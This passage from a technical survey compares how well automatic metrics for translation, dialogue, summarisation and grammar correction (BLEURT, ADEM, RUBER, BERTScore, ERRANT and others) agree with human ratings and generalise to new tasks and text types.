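| Synthetic errors | 836 | Competitive with those metrics |
| Synthetic errors and translation ratings | None | About level with BERTScore |

The last row shows the effect of the change of task alone, because this version of BLEURT was trained only on translations. On translation, its Kendall's tau was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the BERTScore version built on the same BERT model. On WebNLG, the two were about level. Training on translation ratings evidently still helped BLEURT compare English sentences with references.

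New ratings didn't always improve the metric quickly. When the test outputs came from systems absent from the training data, the version without synthetic errors still trailed the unsupervised metrics in agreement with human ratings of meaning, even after training on a third of the data. Developers of a new data-to-text system face this situation because earlier ratings don't cover their system.

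### ADEM, a dialogue metric trained on ratings

References are much less useful in dialogue than in translation. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, give the example of someone asking "Do you want to watch a movie today?" Acceptable replies include "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out" and "I didn't finish my assignment", which share no words and differ in meaning. A metric that measures similarity to one reply will give the other a low score.

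ADEM was an early attempt to solve this problem with human ratings. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, paid crowd workers to rate how appropriate 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies came from three programs and from people, and 2,872 of them served as training data. A neural network turns the conversation so far, the reference reply and the reply under test into the vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**. ADEM's score is

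$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top}M\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top}N\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The constants α and β keep the initial scores between 1 and 5. ADEM learns the matrices *M* and *N* from the ratings by minimising squared error. These matrices determine how much each part of the reply's vector should match the conversation and the reference. The network that produces the vectors learns only from unrated conversations.

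On 616 test replies, ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings, compared with 0.147 for ROUGE and 0.120 for the best version of BLEU. Before ADEM learned *M* and *N* from the ratings, the same formula had a correlation of −0.010. The vectors were the same, so the whole gain came from training on fewer than 3,000 ratings. This strongly supports the claim that training on ratings improves agreement on familiar material.

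Lowe and colleagues also tested whether ADEM could score replies from a source missing from its training data. They left out each of the four sources in turn and tested ADEM only on replies from that source.

| Source left out of training | Pearson correlation on its replies |
|---|---|
| A program that retrieves replies by shared words | 0.196 |
| A program that retrieves replies with a neural network | 0.027 |
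| A program that generates replies | 0.148 |
| People | 0.148 |

The ADEM paper concluded that the metric generalised to every source except the second. The average correlation of 0.130 is far below 0.436, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because part of the 0.436 comes from telling good sources from bad ones, which is impossible when all the replies come from a single source. The experiment also needed to report the correlation of the fully trained ADEM on each source separately.

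### How ADEM failed

Sai and colleagues tested ADEM on another set of Twitter conversations, with reference replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. They altered or replaced these replies and recorded ADEM's average score.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Reference reply | 2.75 |
| Reference reply with the words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Reference reply with the words jumbled | 2.73 |
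| The conversation so far, repeated as the reply | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" every time | 2.65 |

ADEM's scores for the reference replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34. Correlation ignores scale, so a narrow range is not a fault in itself, but a metric should score a reversed sentence lower than the original. Unfamiliar data can't be the main reason for these failures, because ADEM was also trained on Twitter data.

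Training with squared error is one cause of scores clustering near the average, because it favours middling predictions when the right score is uncertain. This probably happened with xCOMET on long translations. Lowe's team had already noticed that ADEM scored many good replies too low.

Sai's team also attributes ADEM's weaknesses to its formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score reduces to **a**ᵀ**r̂** − *b*, where only **r̂**, the reply's vector, varies. If two good replies score 4.5 and 4.1, any text whose vector lies halfway between theirs must score 4.3, even if it is nonsense. COMET's regressor is a neural network with several layers, so it doesn't have this restriction. ADEM's weaknesses therefore come partly from its early design and are weak evidence about training on ratings in general.

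### Learning from conversations instead of ratings

RUBER, which appeared at about the same time, uses no ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, average two scores. The first is the similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the reference. The second comes from a neural network that judges whether the reply suits the message before it. To train this network, they took about 1.4 million examples from the Chinese forum Douban and paired each message *q* with its real reply *r* and with a randomly chosen reply *r*⁻. The loss is

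$$\max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q,r) + s(q,r^-)\}$$

Here Δ is a fixed margin. COMET-RANK's loss has the same form but uses raters' preferences, while this one relies on the assumption that the real reply is better.

Nine volunteers rated replies from two dialogue systems as bad, borderline or good. The table shows Pearson correlations with their ratings. The last row shows the average agreement between people.

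| Judge | System that retrieves replies | System that generates replies |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.160 | −0.060 |
| ROUGE | 0.284 | 0.175 |
| RUBER's second score alone | 0.428 | 0.414 |
| RUBER | 0.459 | 0.451 |
| Another person | 0.493 | 0.469 |

RUBER agreed with human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, without being trained on human ratings. Most of that agreement came from its second score, which doesn't use a reference. ADEM's correlation with human ratings on Twitter was similar, at 0.436, but the two tests differed in language, systems and raters, so they don't show which approach is better.

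### The same metrics on six datasets

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tests 23 metrics on ten sets of rated dialogues. The table gives Pearson correlations on single replies for the six datasets with references, and the average across them. METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. BERT-RUBER is RUBER with BERT's embeddings, and USR, GRADE and DEB are later reference-free metrics built on pre-trained models.

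| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Topical-Chat | Persona-Chat | ConvAI2 | Daily-Dialog | Empathetic-Dialogues | DSTC6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | Yes, dialogue | −0.060 | −0.141 | −0.060 | 0.064 | −0.036 | 0.151 | −0.014 |
| BLEURT | Yes, translation | 0.216 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.176 | 0.087 | 0.326 | 0.166 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.298 | 0.152 | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.369 | 0.203 |
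| METEOR | No | 0.336 | 0.253 | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.118 | 0.307 | 0.209 |
| RUBER | No | 0.247 | 0.131 | −0.027 | −0.084 | −0.078 | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| BERT-RUBER | No | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.309 | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.236 |
| USR | No | 0.412 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.057 | 0.264 | 0.184 | 0.310 |
| GRADE | No | 0.200 | 0.358 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.330 | 0.119 | 0.309 |
| DEB | No | 0.180 | 0.291 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.300 |

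ADEM's agreement with people almost disappeared. Its best result was on DSTC6, a set of Twitter conversations like those it was trained on. But RUBER, which wasn't trained on any ratings, did nearly as badly on most of the datasets. Giving RUBER BERT's embeddings raised its average from 0.051 to 0.236, so much of ADEM's failure probably comes from its older neural network. Two other metrics in Yeh's comparison combine a modern pre-trained model with narrower human feedback on dialogue. DialogRPT, trained on Reddit users' reactions to replies, averaged only 0.096, and PredictiveEngage, trained on labels of how engaging a reply is, averaged only 0.042. No metric combined such a model with ratings of a reply's overall quality, so the comparison can't show whether those ratings would have helped.

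BLEURT and BERTScore make a fairer comparison because both are built on BERT. BLEURT scored lower than BERTScore on four of the six datasets and on average. Five of the datasets have only 240 to 600 rated replies each, so their correlations could easily be off by 0.1. But DSTC6 has 40,000, and BLEURT was 0.043 behind there too. The supervised metric therefore fell slightly behind the unsupervised one after the move from translation to dialogue, as the stronger claim about generalisation predicts. Neither was good at scoring dialogue, and METEOR, a much simpler metric, did as well as BERTScore.

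The correlations of the dialogue metrics that use no ratings also varied greatly between datasets. USR's correlation was 0.501 on ConvAI2 and 0.057 on DailyDialog. GRADE's fell from 0.566 on ConvAI2 to 0.119 on DSTC6. MAUDE, which was trained on PersonaChat conversations, had a correlation of about 0.35 on PersonaChat and on ConvAI2, which is derived from PersonaChat, but no higher than 0.044 on TopicalChat, DailyDialog or EmpatheticDialogues. Such metrics can overfit to their training conversations. Yeh and colleagues add that developers may have adjusted a metric's design or settings to suit the dataset on which they first tested it.

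Before running their comparison, Yeh's team argued against training a metric on ratings, because it may adapt too closely to the topics and dialogue systems in the rated data. The organisers of one dialogue contest did not allow such training. According to *MME-CRS* (2022), which describes one entry, they supplied 14 rated datasets that entrants could use to check their metrics but not to train them. Entrants could still keep whichever version scored best on those datasets, so the ratings could influence the metric, as they did when a layer was chosen for BERTScore.

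### Better dialogue systems and longer conversations

Overlap metrics did reasonably well on TopicalChat, PersonaChat and DSTC6, where the replies came from fairly simple systems that made crude mistakes an overlap metric can detect. On the three datasets with replies from better systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was between −0.051 and 0.075. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) reports a similar effect from a test with 1,750 dialogue systems, in which metrics agreed less well with human judgments when the comparison covered only the top systems. BLEURT's developers had found the same in translation, for both supervised and unsupervised metrics.

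Longer conversations lowered correlations further. The conversation before the reply averages 23 words in the ConvAI2 data and 87 words in another dataset, FED, where the replies also came from stronger systems. GRADE's correlation on single replies was 0.566 on ConvAI2 and 0.134 on FED.

In the FED dataset, people rated both single replies and whole conversations. DynaEval, a metric designed to judge how a conversation fits together, had correlations with these ratings of 0.319 for replies and 0.503 for conversations. HolisticEval, which relies mainly on a language model, had correlations of 0.122 and −0.276. Each metric's agreement with people therefore differed within the same dataset, depending on whether they had rated replies or conversations.

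### Summarisation

BERTScore ranks translation systems better than overlap metrics do, but Wei and Jia found the reverse for summaries when they applied their analysis of ranking errors to SummEval, a dataset with 100 summaries from each of 17 systems. Three experts rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The table shows how often each metric disagreed with the experts about which of two systems was better.

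| Metric | Disagreement, summaries | Disagreement, translations |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 29.6% | – |
| METEOR | 29.6% | – |
| ROUGE with word embeddings | 31.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 33.0% | 10.2% |
| SUPERT, reference-free | 39.0% | – |
| BLEU | – | 14.1% |
| A repeat of the human ratings | 6.7% | 6.5% |

The last row comes from resampling the ratings. Human ratings were about equally stable in both tasks, so noisy ratings can't explain why BERTScore made over three times as many errors on summaries. Nearly all of its errors came from bias, and more summaries per system would not have removed them.

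BERTScore's deficit against ROUGE is less certain. SummEval has only 136 pairs of systems, so a deficit of 3.4 percentage points is about five pairs. The dataset also has 11 references for each summary, which helps overlap metrics because a good summary is more likely to share wording with at least one of them. With one reference, ROUGE might do worse.

Wei and Jia averaged the four qualities into a single human score, which can hide how well a metric measures each one. Suppose one system's summaries get 5 for fluency and 2 for consistency, another's get 3 and 4, and the two are equal on the other qualities. Their averages are the same, so even a metric that detects invented facts perfectly would not agree better with the human scores by rating the second system higher. A researcher who needs a metric for factual accuracy should compare the metric's scores with the consistency ratings alone.

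None of the five metrics with figures for summaries was trained on summary ratings, so we cannot tell from the comparison what such training would add. We can see that an unsupervised metric can lose much of its accuracy when the task changes. The same can happen within one task, as when BARTScore failed on the very short XSum summaries.

### Grammar correction

Metrics for grammar correction usually compare a system's changes with a person's. M² and ERRANT count how many of the system's edits match edits in the reference and combine precision *P* and recall *R* in the same kind of F-score as chrF, but with β = 0.5 instead of 2. This score, *F*₀.₅, gives precision more weight because a wrong correction is worse for a language learner than a missed one. If a system makes four edits, three of which are among the reference's six, *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.68. GLEU, a variant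 of BLEU, counts word sequences shared with the reference and penalises sequences that the system should have changed but didn't. The I-measure estimates how much the system improved or worsened the original text.

None of these four metrics is trained on ratings, yet their ranking depends heavily on the kind of text. *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2023) reprints Pearson correlations that Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault published in 2019 for exam answers by language learners and two kinds of web text.

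| Metric | Learners' exams | Wikipedia | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.919 | 0.401 | 0.532 |
| M² | 0.860 | 0.346 | 0.580 |
| GLEU | 0.838 | 0.426 | 0.740 |
| I-measure | 0.819 | 0.854 | 0.915 |

The order on Yahoo is the reverse of the order on exams. The task was the same, so the kind of text must account for most of the change. One possible reason is that the web texts need fewer corrections, so leaving a sentence alone is more often right. M² gives a system 0 whether it makes no edits or only wrong ones, whereas the I-measure gives 0 for no edits and a negative score for only wrong ones.

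Napoles's team responded with GMEG, a trained metric designed to work consistently on all three kinds of text. It combines 73 measurements from the four metrics above and others, with weights fitted to human ratings. Novikova's combined metric had failed outside its own domain, but Napoles's team had ratings from every domain in which they wanted to use GMEG. Developers who can collect ratings in all their target domains don't need a metric that generalises to new ones.

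Two other metrics contradict the usual pattern. SOME is supervised and uses BERT models fine-tuned on ratings of grammar, fluency and preserved meaning. IMPARA also fine-tunes BERT, but only on pairs of original and corrected sentences, without ratings. According to Bryant and colleagues, IMPARA agrees with human judgments about as well as SOME or better, but IMPARA is the one that doesn't generalise well to unseen domains. Fine-tuning on one kind of text seems to be what matters here, whether or not that text came with ratings.

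### A different question about the same text

Moving a metric to a new task usually also changes what raters are asked to judge. Translation raters judge whether the meaning is right, while dialogue raters may judge whether a reply is appropriate or interesting. When BLEURT did poorly on dialogue, both the task and the rating criteria had changed.

*Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) introduces SEEDA, a grammar-correction dataset containing corrections to student essays from 12 systems and two human sources. The same three native English speakers judged the same corrections in two ways. In one, they decided whether each edit was valid and whether it fixed an error, and the team computed *F*₀.₅ from their decisions. In the other, they read the whole corrected sentences and ranked up to five of them.

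In an essay on hereditary disease, a system corrected a garbled sentence to "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?" The annotators tied this correction for first place when they judged the edits, since each edit was valid, but put it last when they ranked whole sentences. Their top-ranked sentence began with "Should someone" and ended with "or inform their relatives", which fits the essay's argument about what patients ought to do.

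The two kinds of judgment differ considerably on single sentences, but much less on whole systems. In both rankings, the more freely rewritten human corrections come first and GPT-3.5 second. Across all 15 sets of sentences, including the uncorrected originals, the rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Changing the question that judges are asked therefore apparently matters most when a metric is used on individual texts.

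Kobayashi and colleagues found that metrics agreed better with people on single sentences when both rated edits or both rated whole sentences. Earlier tests compared every metric with whole-sentence rankings, so they probably underrated metrics that score edits, such as ERRANT. They also found that most metrics agreed less well with people on modern neural systems than on older ones. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) separates these two effects by reporting results for each kind of SEEDA rating and by comparing only eight consecutively ranked systems at a time (1 to 8, then 2 to 9, and so on).

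A supervised metric can score only the qualities its raters judged. Sellam's team, for example, treated the WebNLG ratings for meaning, grammar and fluency as three separate tasks for BLEURT. With a prompted language model, a developer can change which quality is scored by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new ratings.

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) tests language models as judges against both kinds of SEEDA rating and finds them state of the art. However, both kinds of rating cover the same student essays, so a judge that does well on each can handle a change in what raters are asked but may still do worse on other kinds of text. The reversal between exam answers and Yahoo posts shows how large the effect of text type can be.
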